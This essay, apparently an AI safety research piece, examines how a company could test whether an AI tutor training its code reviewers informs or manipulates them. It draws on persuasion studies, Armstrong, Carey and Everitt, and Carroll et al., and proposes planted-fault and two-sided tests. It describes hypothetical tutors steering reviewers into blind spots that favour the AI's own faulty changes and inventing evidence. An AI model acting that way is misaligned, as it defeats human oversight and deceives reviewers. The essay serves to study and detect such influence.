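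The newer models in the conspiracy experiments changed people's beliefs more than GPT-4o had, with no consistent change in whether it was easier to persuade people toward conspiracy beliefs or away from them. More people could therefore end up believing falsehoods even if truth's advantage stays the same.

### Persuasion experiments and tutoring

None of the persuasion experiments tested tutoring. Conversations typically lasted five to fifteen minutes, while a reviewer might learn from the same tutor for months. The researchers usually asked people about the claim they had just discussed, but a reviewer has to apply what they learned to new changes. In most of the experiments, the AI also argued for an assigned side. A tutor that explains a whole subject might be less persuasive about any single claim, or more persuasive because the reviewer has come to trust it.

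None of these experiments tests all three criteria. Costello and colleagues come closest, because they tested both directions and then told people that the AI might have misled them. But they did not give people time with the original evidence or test whether the AI influenced people by engaging their reasoning or by bypassing it.

| Study | Judges | What the AI did | Main result | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
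| Khan and colleagues | Trained people (953 verdicts) and language models | Argued for right or wrong answers about unseen stories | People were right 60 per cent of the time alone, 78 with one adviser and 88 with a debate | Sensitivity |
| *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* | Judges of subjective questions | Argued for or against the side it favoured | More persuasive when arguing for the side it favoured | None directly, as there were no right answers |
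| Liu and colleagues | 888 quiz takers in the main study | Argued for right or wrong answers | Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points or lowered it by 15.1 | Sensitivity |
| Costello and colleagues | 3,996 adults | Argued for or against conspiracy theories | Similar effects both ways, unless the AI favoured accurate claims | Sensitivity, and endorsement in part |
| Danry and colleagues | 1,192 adults | Gave honest or deceptive verdicts, with or without explanations | Deceptive explanations misled people more than deceptive verdicts alone | Sensitivity, and bypass in part |
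| Hackenburg and colleagues | 6,923 adults | Argued for policies or asked for donations | More persuasive than elite debaters and professional fundraisers | Bypass and endorsement, both in part |
| Schut and colleagues | Four chess grandmasters | Supplied concepts that researchers turned into lessons | All four improved at solving the positions | None directly, but it had an outside standard |

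## Lessons that change the judge's concepts or values

Researchers could score the quiz and story experiments because the right answers stayed the same whatever the AI told people. But some lessons change what the judge counts as a right answer. The criteria are weaker in those cases, because every check compares the judge's verdicts or opinions with a standard that the lesson may also have changed.

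Suppose the payments company's tutor gives the reviewer three lessons. The first teaches a fact about a single function: the code that rounds refunds also rounds the amounts on tax invoices. The second replaces the reviewer's concept of a safe change, from one that causes no fault to one that the company can undo before any customer loses money. The third is about risk. The reviewer used to consider a wrong approval nine times as bad as a wrong rejection, but comes to think it only three times as bad after the tutor argues that delays hurt customers too.

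| Criterion | Fact about rounding | New concept of a safe change | New view of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | Gives an answer | Catches pressure and drill, but not a slanted concept | Catches only crude methods |
| Endorsement | Gives an answer | Depends on which concept the judge reflects with | The judge before the lesson and the judge after it may disagree |
| Sensitivity | Gives an answer | Gives one only after somebody decides which outcomes count | Gives none |

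### The fact about rounding

The company can check the claim by searching the code for every place that uses the rounding function, and the answer doesn't depend on what the reviewer has learned. It can also repeat the test with altered copies of the code, including one in which tax invoices have their own rounding code. A control judge with the code and an afternoon to study it can say whether they would endorse the belief. Reviewers who relied on flattery instead of the code will struggle to say where the function is used. The lesson has not changed how anyone would carry out these checks.

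### The new concept of a safe change

The company would normally test the new concept by comparing the reviewer's verdicts with past changes. Here is an invented record of 100 of those changes.

| Past changes | Company could undo it in time | Company could not |
|---|---|---|
| Caused no fault | 60 | 10 |
| Caused a fault | 20 | 10 |

A reviewer who applied the old concept perfectly would approve the 70 changes that caused no fault, while one who applied the new concept perfectly would approve the 80 that the company could undo. If the answer key lists the changes that caused no fault, the retrained reviewer is right about only 70 of the 100, with an acceptance gap of 0.19. If the key lists the changes that the company could undo, the retrained reviewer is right about all 100, and a reviewer with the old concept is right about 70. The two-sided test therefore gives the better score to the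 reviewer who shares the concept of whoever wrote the key.

The company can avoid part of this problem by counting things that matter under both concepts, such as lost payments and hours of disruption. (Winning games was such an outside standard for AlphaZero's chess concepts.) In the example, neither reviewer approves any of the 10 faulty changes that the company could not undo. Using the new concept lets through 10 more changes overall and 20 more faults, all brief. The tutor may be wrong about whether the company can undo a change in time, which is a question of fact. Counting cannot settle whether 10 extra changes are worth 20 brief faults, because that is a question of value.

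The neutral restatement is less useful here than it was for flattery, because any plain version of the lesson needs a word for the new category, and "safe", "reversible" and "quick to repair" would each bias the reader differently.

Relying on endorsement raises the self-certification problem again, because a reviewer who has learned the new concept sees no mistakes when looking back at the 20 brief faults. An untaught control judge sees 20 mistakes, but may lack a useful idea. The company could have someone other than the tutor teach the control judge both concepts and then ask which one the judge would use, though the answer would depend partly on how well that person teaches.

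### The new view of risk

Count the approval of a safe change as a gain of 1 and a rejection as 0. If a wrong approval is k times as bad as a wrong rejection, approving a change that has a chance p of being safe is worth

p − k(1 − p),

which is positive when p is greater than k/(k + 1). The reviewer's threshold was 0.9 when k was 9, and it is 0.75 now that k is 3. A change with a 0.8 chance of being safe used to be worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0, so the reviewer rejected it. It is now worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the reviewer approves it. The lesson changed no belief about the code, and each verdict is correct given the weights behind it.

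The sensitivity criterion can't be applied here because this question has no answer key. An assessor could still use the bypass criterion to identify a tutor that wore the reviewer down. But suppose the tutor plays a recording of a customer who could not pay her rent because a payment failed. The recording is upsetting and might make the reviewer stricter, but it may also be the best way to learn how bad a failed payment is. Removing all the emotion from this lesson might therefore remove part of its content.

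The company could at least test how easily the tutor moves reviewers in either direction by having it argue for a stricter standard with half of them and a looser one with the rest. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a similar experiment, with one condition meant to make people's moral judgements stricter, one meant to make them more lenient, and a control. It reports that a persuasive chatbot shifted people in the intended direction and that the shifts persisted. If the tutor can move reviewers either way, their new standard mostly reflects the side it argued for. The standard may still be right, but the company can't treat the reviewers' agreement as independent support for it.

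### Armstrong's argument that explaining and manipulating look the same

Stuart Armstrong, who works on how AI systems could learn human values, doubts that anyone can define manipulation without first working out much of what people value. In *How much can value learning be disentangled*, he imagines a fully well-meaning AI that wants to tell a less intelligent person something important. It will simplify, stress whatever helps the person understand, and leave out details, some of them arguably relevant. A clever manipulator would do the same. Requiring the AI to tell the truth does not distinguish teaching from manipulation, since even the whole truth can mislead if the AI chooses the order in which to present it.

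Armstrong concludes that the only difference between teaching and manipulation is whether the person ends up with a better understanding, which he considers very hard to measure. He adds that an AI rewarded for producing understanding is trying to put its listener in a particular state of mind, which is what we wanted to stop a manipulator from doing.

In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) applies a similar argument to values. Corrigibility is, roughly, an AI's disposition to help its user and keep the user in control. He describes an ageing billionaire who asks his valet for the family photo albums while deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The valet could skew the decision by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. He could avoid this by choosing a representative selection, or by asking the billionaire what he wants to judge them on.

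This solution fails if the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. The valet could stress low administrative costs, the number of lives saved or the needs of people nearby. Each would fit the billionaire's vague ideas but lead to a different choice. The billionaire has no settled criteria for a representative selection to reflect, because his values are, in Armstrong's words, "underdefined, contradictory, and manipulable".

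The lesson about rounding is like the albums example, and the lesson about risk is like the charity example. If the reviewer has never thought about how to weigh a delay against a failed payment, the tutor's lesson may create the standard that the company would want to use to judge that lesson.

Armstrong accepts that an AI could learn to avoid threats, tricks and emotional abuse, but he thinks forbidding such methods would be pointless if it could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour of conversation. We would have to compare the person's resulting values with the ones they should ideally have ended up with, which means solving most of the problem of human values.

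### Asking the tutor what it wants

Paul Christiano, replying to Armstrong, proposed asking the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it said it wanted him to believe X, he would tell it to stop trying to influence him in ways he didn't endorse. If it lied, it would have to invent an elaborate set of lies to answer follow-up questions, and he hoped people could detect them.

Armstrong answered that the valet could truthfully say he was doing his best to help the billionaire write his will. Wei Dai raised the possibility of an honest AI with a biased understanding of moral philosophy. Such an AI could explain its arguments so clearly that they are very convincing, answer every question truthfully, and still persuade the user of something wrong. Questions about its motives would not reveal the bias, because its motives are good.

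Wei Dai also asked whether the AI should answer to the user as they were when the conversation began or as they are now, with different values. Christiano chose the current user, and said that the AI should influence people's values only in the way they want. Wei Dai replied that people may have only a vague idea of how they want their values to change, in which case the AI's own tendencies will largely determine the change. In another online discussion of corrigibility, a participant argued that no objective standard separates manipulation from education, so overseers will have to apply their own views. For example, an AI told to keep someone alive might convert them to a religion because a church would give them a support group, and an overseer might regard this as ordinary religious education.

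Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, was less worried about the charity case. He thought almost any of the valet's approaches would be acceptable if the valet had no ulterior motive, though ideally the valet would list the ways he could convince the billionaire and ask which one the billionaire endorsed. A tutor could do something similar by showing the reviewer what would have happened to last year's changes under several thresholds. This would limit the tutor's power to promote one standard, although it would still choose which consequences to show.

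### Byrnes's search for a definition

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modelled on the human brain, reaches a similar conclusion in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He thinks it is very hard to find a principled difference between good ways of changing people's goals, which we call counsel, and bad ways, which we call brainwashing.

Byrnes starts his explanation with how people think about free will. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we trace the act back to Bob's will instead of yours. This assumes that a chain of causes starts with a person's will, but everyone's desires have earlier causes. The better an AI can predict those desires, the less sense the distinction between Bob's will and yours makes to it. Byrnes adds that the words partly express approval or disapproval, since people say "counsel"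 when they like an influence and "manipulation" when they don't.

Byrnes then looks for a better definition in other people's work. Max Harms suggested comparing a person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and penalising any difference. Harms acknowledged that this would discourage the AI even from talking about the history of philosophy, and Byrnes points out that ordinary facts can change what people want. Abram Demski's definition of agency covers anyone whose results we can predict more easily than their methods, but that would still include a person who had been brainwashed into wanting paperclips and pursued them cleverly. Penalising large effects does not help either, since good advice and manipulation can both have them.

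Another approach is to have the AI provide information without caring what people end up wanting. Byrnes considers this close to our intuitions but rejects it because he doubts that an AI like the ones he studies could explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understood it. Since beliefs and desires are entangled, a tutor that works hard to change what the reviewer believes also influences what the reviewer wants.

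Byrnes wants a definition that he can build into an AI's motives and that will still work when the AI becomes far more capable than people. The payments company needs less, because it only has to decide whether a reviewer's verdicts are good enough for a particular job. If a developer trained its tutor to pass the company's checks, part of Byrnes's problem would return, because the tutor could learn to influence the reviewer in ways the checks miss.

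### Teachers already measure understanding

A commenter on *How much can value learning be disentangled* objected that, on Armstrong's account, a teacher who wants a student to understand something is manipulating the student. The commenter also doubted that understanding is so hard to measure, since teachers seem to manage it. Armstrong replied that some groups, especially religious ones, regard secular schooling as indoctrination, and that we can tell teaching from indoctrination only by using some of our own values.

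The commenter answered that truth does not depend on anyone's values, so there could be a neutral rule for sharing it, such as telling students the facts they would find most surprising. Others replied that nobody can learn everything, and that choosing which truths to learn requires a goal. Armstrong eventually said he thought explanation could be defined, but he was not confident that explanation without manipulation could be.

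Another commenter showed that a better understanding can lead to worse choices. Suppose you think slot machine A pays 1 on average and machine B pays 2, when they really pay 1/2 and 2/3. You play B, which is the better machine. Someone then shows you many honest results from B, and you correctly lower your estimate for it to 2/3. Your total error has fallen from 1.83 to 0.5, but you switch to A and earn less. If the person intended this, the commenter would call it manipulation.

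Measuring understanding is possible and useful, but a school exam would not detect this trick. The company should test the reviewer on decisions that require comparing several facts, as well as on each fact separately.

### Ruling out the clear cases

People often handle clear cases without a definition that covers the unclear ones. Armstrong says that extreme manipulation differs from explanation even though no boundary separates them, and that banning certain practices could help, especially while the AI's abilities are limited. The commenter who defended teachers suggested borrowing a rule from computer security, where listing what is allowed and refusing everything else is usually safer than listing what is forbidden. The company could let the tutor teach facts if it cites the code or the failure report, allow new concepts only after testing them on agreed outcomes, and forbid lessons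 about acceptable risk.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use may disempower people, sorts real conversations using working rules for when a change of values counts as distortion. A change does not count if the person reflected on the AI's view, integrated it thoughtfully and feels that it represents their own values, or if the change follows naturally from correcting a factual mistake. An assessor can check the correction against evidence. The rule about reflection is weaker for judging a tutor, because it relies on how the person feels after the influence.

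*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, and suggests that a human tutor may be the right comparison in education. If the company allowed the AI tutor to move the reviewer's threshold by no more than 0.05 in total, the tutor could not lower it from 0.9 to 0.75. This would limit the damage from a bad lesson, but a reviewer who really was too cautious would remain so.

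### A formal condition on influencing the overseer

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, show that it is possible to state mathematically when a person controls an AI. They consider a person who can ask a system to shut down, for example a chatbot trained to keep people talking. The system might talk the person out of making the request, or ignore it. The person is in control, in their sense, if the system meets three conditions:

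1. Obedience: it always shuts down when the person asks.
2. Vigilance: it ensures that the person asks whenever shutting down would be better for them than letting it continue.
3. Caution: shutting it down never leaves the person worse off, on average, than a neutral outcome.

Caution stops the system from making itself indispensable. The vigilance condition restricts how the system may influence its overseer. Write U for the person's utility, which measures how good the outcome is for them, and I for the information they have when they decide. A vigilant person requests shutdown whenever

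E[U | I] < E[U if the system shuts down | I],

where E stands for the expected value. Carey and Everitt prove that a system meeting all three conditions gives the person at least a neutral outcome on average. They prefer to define control by behaviour because people can test that more easily than a system's intentions.

Vigilance can be applied to software review by treating the rejection of a change as the request to shut down. The condition is then that, after the tutor's lesson, the reviewer rejects every change that would do more harm than good on average, given what the reviewer knows. The lesson about one-module changes fails this condition if changes that stay inside one module and pass the tests are dangerous enough. But the tutor that chose a test to win approvals satisfies it. When the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, approving a change that passes that test has an expected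 value of exactly zero, so it is no worse than rejecting the change.

The condition assumes that we already know U. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this, and note that anyone who knew a person's true utility function could simply build a system to maximise it. They hope that methods such as debate can approximate vigilance without that knowledge. When the tutor teaches the fact about rounding, the company can supply a good enough U by deciding how bad each mistake is. But the tutor's lesson about risk alters U itself. Vigilance requires the reviewer to reject the change with a 0.8 chance of being safe if k is 9, but not if k is 3.

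The definition also permits some manipulation, because a system could influence people's moods or preferences if it did enough good at the same time. For instance, it could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Carey and Everitt have defined control over shutdown precisely, which answers the claim that nothing in this area can be made precise, but we still need to decide what the overseer should value.

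### Judging by the earlier or the later preferences

One could try to avoid that decision by using the reviewer's own preferences from either before or after the lesson. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show that each choice fails in some cases. They extend a standard mathematical model of decision-making to let the reward function, which scores how much a person likes each outcome, change over time, including through the AI's influence.

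In one example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. At first he never wants to see them, but once they have converted him, he always does. Judged by his final preferences, converting him is the best thing the AI can do. Adding up his satisfaction at each step also favors converting him if the AI plans for more than two steps, because Bob scores the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100.

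Judging by his initial preferences gives the right answer here, but only because he started out with no interest in conspiracy theories. If he had started as a believer, the same standard would have the AI keep him believing, and convert him again if he stopped. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but will hate it if he becomes one. An AI that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

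Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They also observe that the story about Bob can be changed to make the influence seem good while the mathematics stays the same, so someone with only the model could not tell which story was true.

A tutor rewarded whenever the taught reviewer approves its work is, in effect, rewarded for satisfying the preferences the reviewer has after the teaching. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about training language models on ratings that people give after reading the answer. The tutor could get more approvals by lowering the reviewer's threshold from 0.9 to 0.75, and the reviewer would be content. But if the company used the earlier threshold instead, a reviewer who had been far too cautious could never learn to be less so.

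The most cautious of the eight objectives accepts an AI's behaviour only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as having the AI do nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. The company could apply a similar test to individual verdicts. Both before and after the lesson, the reviewer would approve a change with a 0.95 chance of being safe and reject one with a 0.6 chance. The lesson affects the verdict only when the chance is between 0.75 and 0.9, and the company could send those changes to whoever is responsible for its risk policy.

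### How much of this applies to facts

Most of what the reviewer needs to learn is factual, such as which modules share data and what caused past failures. Armstrong's point about selection applies to these lessons too, because a tutor must choose which facts to teach and in what order. But for facts, the company can measure the result he says matters by using records the tutor did not write to test whether reviewers make better decisions about past changes. Armstrong thought that ensuring accurate and informative answers was an unsolved problem but might be solvable.

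Deciding which facts matter still takes values, as he told the commenter who defended teachers. However, the company can settle the relevant values before the lesson by deciding how bad a lost payment is compared with a day's delay. The test then depends on the company's values rather than the tutor's, and two people who disagree about acceptable risk can still agree on whether the tax invoices use the rounding function. When only the tutor can check a fact, the company still has a standard but too little evidence to apply it, which is a serious problem.

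The sceptics have a stronger case when a factual lesson changes values as a side effect. A reviewer who learns that failed payments have left customers without rent money may reasonably become stricter. Values can also shift when nobody is teaching them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked for no more than ten minutes with an AI acting as a thinking partner. The AI neither named any values nor tried to persuade them, but their reported priorities moved toward personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the study's scale compared with a control group. The effect faded quickly, but a reviewer might give a verdict before it did.

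To look for such effects, the company can show reviewers changes whose chance of being safe an engineer has already worked out, and find the chance at which they start to approve. If a month of lessons about old failures lowers that threshold from 0.9 to 0.75, the tutor has taught more than facts, perhaps by choosing failures that turned out to be harmless. The company can then check whether the full set of failures supports the new threshold. In the meantime, it can ask reviewers only to estimate the chance that a change is safe, and apply its own threshold to their estimates.

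## Using the checks together

The payments company has to decide whether to act on the reviewer's verdicts. No established protocol exists for combining the checks, so the sequence below combines published methods: comparing people's beliefs before and after an AI influences them, randomly assigning the AI a true or false claim, and planting errors to see what reviewers catch. Nobody appears to have tried the whole sequence on an AI tutor.

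### Before the lesson

Before the lesson, the reviewer needs to spend about an hour writing down what would make it a good one and what finding would make them drop a rule, because the lesson may change their standards. The company should write down its own standards at the same time, including how much worse a wrong approval is than a wrong rejection and which results would count as a failure. Otherwise a manager with a release date to meet can pick the most flattering measure afterwards.

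Next, the company measures how accurate the reviewer is before the lesson, using changes whose faults it knows. Without this baseline, it can't tell whether the lesson helped, because a reviewer who catches half of the faults afterward may have caught a third of them before, or two thirds. This takes many hours of skilled work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors took a median of about fifty minutes to review each piece of AI-written code. At that rate, 100 changes would take about 83 hours.

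The company also keeps several comparable programmers untaught, as control judges. They review the same changes as the reviewer, at about the same times, so that the company can tell the effect of the lesson from the effect of practice. The company has to choose them now, because nobody can unlearn a lesson. It gives up their time and whatever they might have learned from the lesson.

### During the lesson

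The company keeps everything the tutor and the reviewer write, along with the tutor's exact version and instructions. Tarsney proposes similar records for AI-generated content in general, covering which model produced it, the prompt, and the full unedited output. The company should also log which past changes the tutor opened, since the lesson shows only the ones it used. If the reviewer later misses a certain kind of fault, an assessor can look up what information the tutor had about it and what it taught, though reading the records takes much more work than storing them.

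A second AI system also restates the lesson in neutral words for another group of reviewers, to separate the lesson's content from the tutor's presentation. This requires extra reviewers and someone to check that the restatement is accurate.

The tutor should have as little information as possible about the tests throughout. Tarsney likewise recommends that AI systems monitoring another system for deception have complete information about it, while it has almost none about them.

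### After the lesson

The company runs the two-sided test on claims it can check, to see whether the tutor's pupils accept true claims more readily than false ones. It should use other reviewers for this, because someone who has just learned that several lessons were false will be unusually suspicious at work, which would distort the remaining tests. Most of the work is in preparing the answer key and running the hundreds of lessons needed for a clear result.

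The two-sided test measures whether people accept a claim they are shown. In ordinary work, nobody picks out a claim for the reviewer to judge, so the reviewer has to notice that something is wrong. The planted-fault test measures whether reviewers notice by putting known errors into the changes they examine.

Some weeks later, the control judges study a random sample of the changes that the reviewer approved, using the original records, and only then read the lesson. The delay gives real failures time to appear. The company should also test the reviewer again. In a training trial for scientific peer reviewers, the trained reviewers found more errors at first, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later, according to a summary published by ASAPbio. The drawback of waiting is that the new changes must either wait too or go out to only a few customers.

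### Planting faults

Programmers have planted bugs since the 1970s to estimate how many real ones remain. Airports use a similar method to test baggage screeners. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require a system that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, and that it is also used to identify screeners who miss too much. Some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the test less useful.

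The closest precedent for testing people before and after teaching comes from medicine. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomly assigned 607 reviewers at the medical journal *BMJ* to one of two kinds of training or to none. Each reviewer received the same three papers, in which the researchers had planted nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors before training, 2.71 in the second paper and 3.0 in the third. Training made little difference. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* cites a trial of 418 reviewers in which those with training found 3.25 of nine errors and those without found 2.7. So even expert reviewers miss most planted errors, and a short course may not help them much.

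The payments company could have an engineer insert faults into changes that the AI wrote. Contractors did this for McAleese and colleagues, adding subtle bugs to AI-written code and explaining each one as if they had caught it in review. People who later judged whether a review had found the bug agreed with each other more when they had such a description. The company should count a fault as caught only if the reviewer identifies it, because otherwise someone who rejected every change would get a perfect score. The test also needs sound changes for the same reason. In the trial that ASAPbio summarises, training made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection, and a reviewer who has only become stricter may look better informed.

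The score depends largely on which faults are chosen. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewer found all five textbook bugs in every run, but its detection rate for bugs that required knowledge of a particular business ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The company therefore needs faults of many kinds, including ones that have caused failures in this software. It can't know in advance what the lesson will cover, so after the lesson, someone who has not seen the scores should sort the faults into kinds the lesson covered and kinds it did not.

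Reviewers can know that the company sometimes plants faults, but not where or when. The company needs to keep a separate register of the faults and block the release of any change that contains one.

### A higher score with a new blind spot

Suppose the reviewer examines 80 faults before the lesson and 80 different but equally difficult ones after it, and the lesson covers half of each set.

| Planted faults | Caught before the lesson | Caught after the lesson |
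|---|---|---|
| Kinds the lesson covers | 16 of 40 (40 per cent) | 34 of 40 (85 per cent) |
| Other kinds | 16 of 40 (40 per cent) | 8 of 40 (20 per cent) |
| All | 32 of 80 (40 per cent) | 42 of 80 (52.5 per cent) |

The reviewer now catches half as many of the faults that the lesson left out, but a company that looked only at the total would miss this and be pleased.

The total also depends on having equal numbers of both kinds of fault. If a share s of the faults in real changes are of the kinds the lesson covers, the reviewer catches 0.85s + 0.20(1 − s) of all faults after the lesson. This is below the original 40 per cent when s is less than about 0.31. If s is 0.2, for example, the reviewer catches 33 per cent, so the lesson has made the reviews worse. The AI also writes the changes, so if its training rewards approval, its faults may shift towards the kinds that reviewers miss.

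The gain on the lesson's own topics is far too large to be luck, but the loss on the other kinds of fault is less certain. If each fault is an independent trial, the drop of 20 percentage points has a standard error of 10 points, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 40 points. The company would need about 80 faults of the other kinds in each round to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real drop of this size.

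It would need still more if several faults were versions of the same mistake. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared two AI review methods on eight cases, running each case three times. One method found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and the other in 14. If the runs were independent, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance would be 0.017. Allowing for the repeated runs raised it to 0.0625, above the usual limit of 0.05.

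The second set of faults may also have been harder than the first. The control judges' scores can show this, because they review both sets without taking the lesson. If their scores are also lower on the second set, the company should consider the difficulty of the faults before it suspects the tutor.

### Poor teaching or steering

An honest tutor could easily produce this result. Suppose it concentrates on shared data because shared data caused most past failures. The reviewer has limited time for each change and now spends most of it looking for shared data, so timing faults, such as two refunds arriving at the same moment, get less attention than before.

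A tutor that steers the reviewer, even without planning to, could produce the same scores. Its own changes might often fail when two refunds arrive together, while its lessons might be excellent on shared data but imply that the automatic tests cover timing.

Experiments have given different results on how easily help with some faults distracts people from others. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 29 developers review programs containing planted problems. Some began with a ChatGPT review, which reported an average of 42 per cent of the problems. They still found a median of only 50 per cent, the same as developers who worked without it. Together they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the developers without the review, and mostly kept to the places ChatGPT had pointed out.

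Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, found less cause for concern. Some of their 85 developers saw a comment pointing out one bug before they reviewed a code change. When the bug was of a kind that reviewers seldom look for, 62 per cent of those who saw the comment found another like it, compared with 11 per cent of those who didn't. For a different kind of bug, the figures were 66 per cent with the comment and 82 per cent without it. This second difference was not statistically significant, so Spadini and colleagues conclude that the comment was a reminder, not a distraction. But only 38 people reviewed that change, and the results are compatible with the comment lowering the detection rate for the different kind of bug by as much as about 43 percentage points or raising it by as much as about 11. In a second change, where the comment pointed out a more familiar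 kind of bug, it made no clear difference to how often reviewers found either kind.

To distinguish poor teaching from steering, the company could start by checking which faults the reviewer stopped catching. Suppose that 20 of the 40 other faults are of kinds that the AI often introduces in its own changes, and that the reviewer used to catch 8 of those and 8 of the rest. If the reviewer now catches 4 of each, their attention has probably narrowed in general. If they catch none of the AI's typical faults but still catch 8 of the others, the blind spot benefits the AI. This still doesn't prove steering, because a tutor that doesn't understand timing would make timing mistakes and also fail to teach the reviewer to catch them.

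To test that explanation, the company can restart the tutor from the same point, with the same records, and tell it that the reviewer will judge another system's work. If the new lesson explains timing faults well, the tutor knew how to teach them, and the omission depended on whose work was under review. If timing is still missing, ignorance becomes more likely, although the tutor may also omit the topic out of a habit from training.

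The reviewer's behaviour is another clue. *First Come First Served* (2022) recorded how long each file stayed visible on the reviewer's screen and which bugs the reviewer found. If the taught reviewer hardly looks at the timing code, the lesson may simply have drawn attention elsewhere. If the reviewer reads the code carefully and says that the tests will catch any problem, the assessor can search the record for where that idea came from.

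Finally, an engineer with no stake in the changes could teach the same topics for the same number of hours. If that engineer's pupils lose as much on the other kinds of fault, the choice of topics is enough to explain the result. Spadini and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which developers who read the test code first found more defects in the tests but fewer maintainability problems in the main code, even though nobody was steering them.

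The company should immediately stop relying on the reviewer to catch the other kinds of fault, even before it knows what caused the loss. The repair depends on the cause. An honest tutor can add the missing topics and the company can repeat the test, but if the evidence points to steering, someone else should teach those topics.

### What a pass or a failure allows

The table separates the two checks for sensitivity because they need different materials and support different decisions.

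| Criterion | What the company can measure | What it needs | What a capable tutor can do | What a pass allows | What a failure calls for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | How much wording and pressure change verdicts | A neutral restatement, comparison groups, known answers | Steer through its choice of true facts | Ruling out crude pressure | Teaching the content again in plainer form |
| Endorsement | Whether people still approve after studying the records | Control judges, original records, weeks of time | Shape the standards people reflect with, or teach what nobody else can assess | Continuing to use the tutor, if the other checks agree | Investigating each objection |
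| Sensitivity, by the two-sided test | Shares of true and false claims accepted | An answer key and hundreds of lessons | Recognise the test, or be accurate only where people can check | Trusting pupils' beliefs about similar claims | Not trusting beliefs that rest on this tutor's word |
| Sensitivity, by planted faults | Shares of faults caught, inside and outside the lesson | A baseline, hidden faults, sound changes | Make mistakes of kinds that nobody planted | Using verdicts on the kinds tested, at the measured error rate | Limiting or suspending the reviewer's role |

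The company should not average these results, because two tutors with the same middling score could call for different decisions.

### When the criteria disagree

A lesson can pass the truth check but fail the endorsement check. Suppose the tutor invents a story about a ruined customer to convince reviewers that other modules read the refund table. The claim about the modules is true, and the tutor's pupils are good at separating true claims from false ones in the two-sided test. But when reviewers learn that the customer never existed, they are angry and reject the lesson.

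The company can keep the belief about the refund table, because anyone can confirm it in the code, but it should reteach that belief from the code so that reviewers hold it for the right reason. The tutor has shown that it will invent evidence for a conclusion it favours, so the company should stop accepting its word on claims that the company cannot check. Reviewers may also refuse to work with a tutor that deceives them, and their complaint would be fair even if every verdict were right.

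In the reverse case, the reviewer and the control judges all endorse a lesson whose pupils accept false claims almost as often as true ones. If the lesson is about the code, the company should first recheck the answer key, which may contain mistakes. If the key is right, the failed truth test should outweigh the endorsements, because the payments will fail even if everyone is satisfied with the lesson. If the lesson is about acceptable risk, there is no answer key, so the company has to rely on endorsement or settle the question itself.

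A failure on the bypass criterion alone, such as the tutor's encouragement of a nervous reviewer, is often tolerable if the reviewer still catches as many faults as before. The company should still watch for growing dependence on the tutor, which might not affect the scores until the tutor is wrong.

### Approving a system instead of a change

So far the reviewer has approved single changes, most of which the company can reverse. Suppose the company now asks the reviewer whether the AI is safe enough to release changes with no review at all. If the reviewer wrongly says no, the company pays for more months of reviewing and can reconsider with better evidence. If the reviewer wrongly says yes, the AI may release thousands of bad changes unchecked. Tarsney warns that a misaligned AI might need only one or two successful deceptions to gain a decisive advantage.

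The reviewer's threshold for such a decision is still k/(k + 1), where a wrong approval is k times as bad as a wrong rejection. If half of such systems are unsafe and the reviewer approves every safe one, the reviewer must approve at most one in k of the unsafe ones to meet that threshold.

When k is 9, a reviewer who catches all 26 planted faults in a test has shown with 95 per cent confidence that their miss rate is low enough. When k is 999, the reviewer would have to catch all of about 3,000. That would take 2,500 hours at fifty minutes per fault, and a single miss would mean starting a larger test. The planted faults would also have to resemble the ways an AI system could be unsafe, and nobody has a complete list of those.

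So for the most serious approvals, the checks can give the company good reason to reject a taught judge, but realistically not enough reason to rely on one.

### As the tutor becomes more capable

The planted-fault test depends on people to think of the faults. A more capable AI may make mistakes that no engineer would imagine, and a high score on familiar faults is weak evidence about those. Another AI system could plant less familiar faults, but the company would then have to trust that system's account of what is wrong with the code.

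The two-sided test covers fewer of the claims that matter, and the control judges may never have enough time to reach an informed view. Neutral restatement comes to need a second system as competent in the subject as the tutor. Even the written record becomes harder to use, but it is still easy to keep, and someone with better tools may be able to read it later.

The tutor may also have more reason to steer people. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, because its reward tends to depend on what they do. They also note that planning over a long period gives a system more opportunities to manipulate. The company could ask the developers to reward the tutor for correct verdicts within a single session instead of for approvals over a year. This would weaken the incentive but would also discourage teaching whose benefits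 take weeks to appear.

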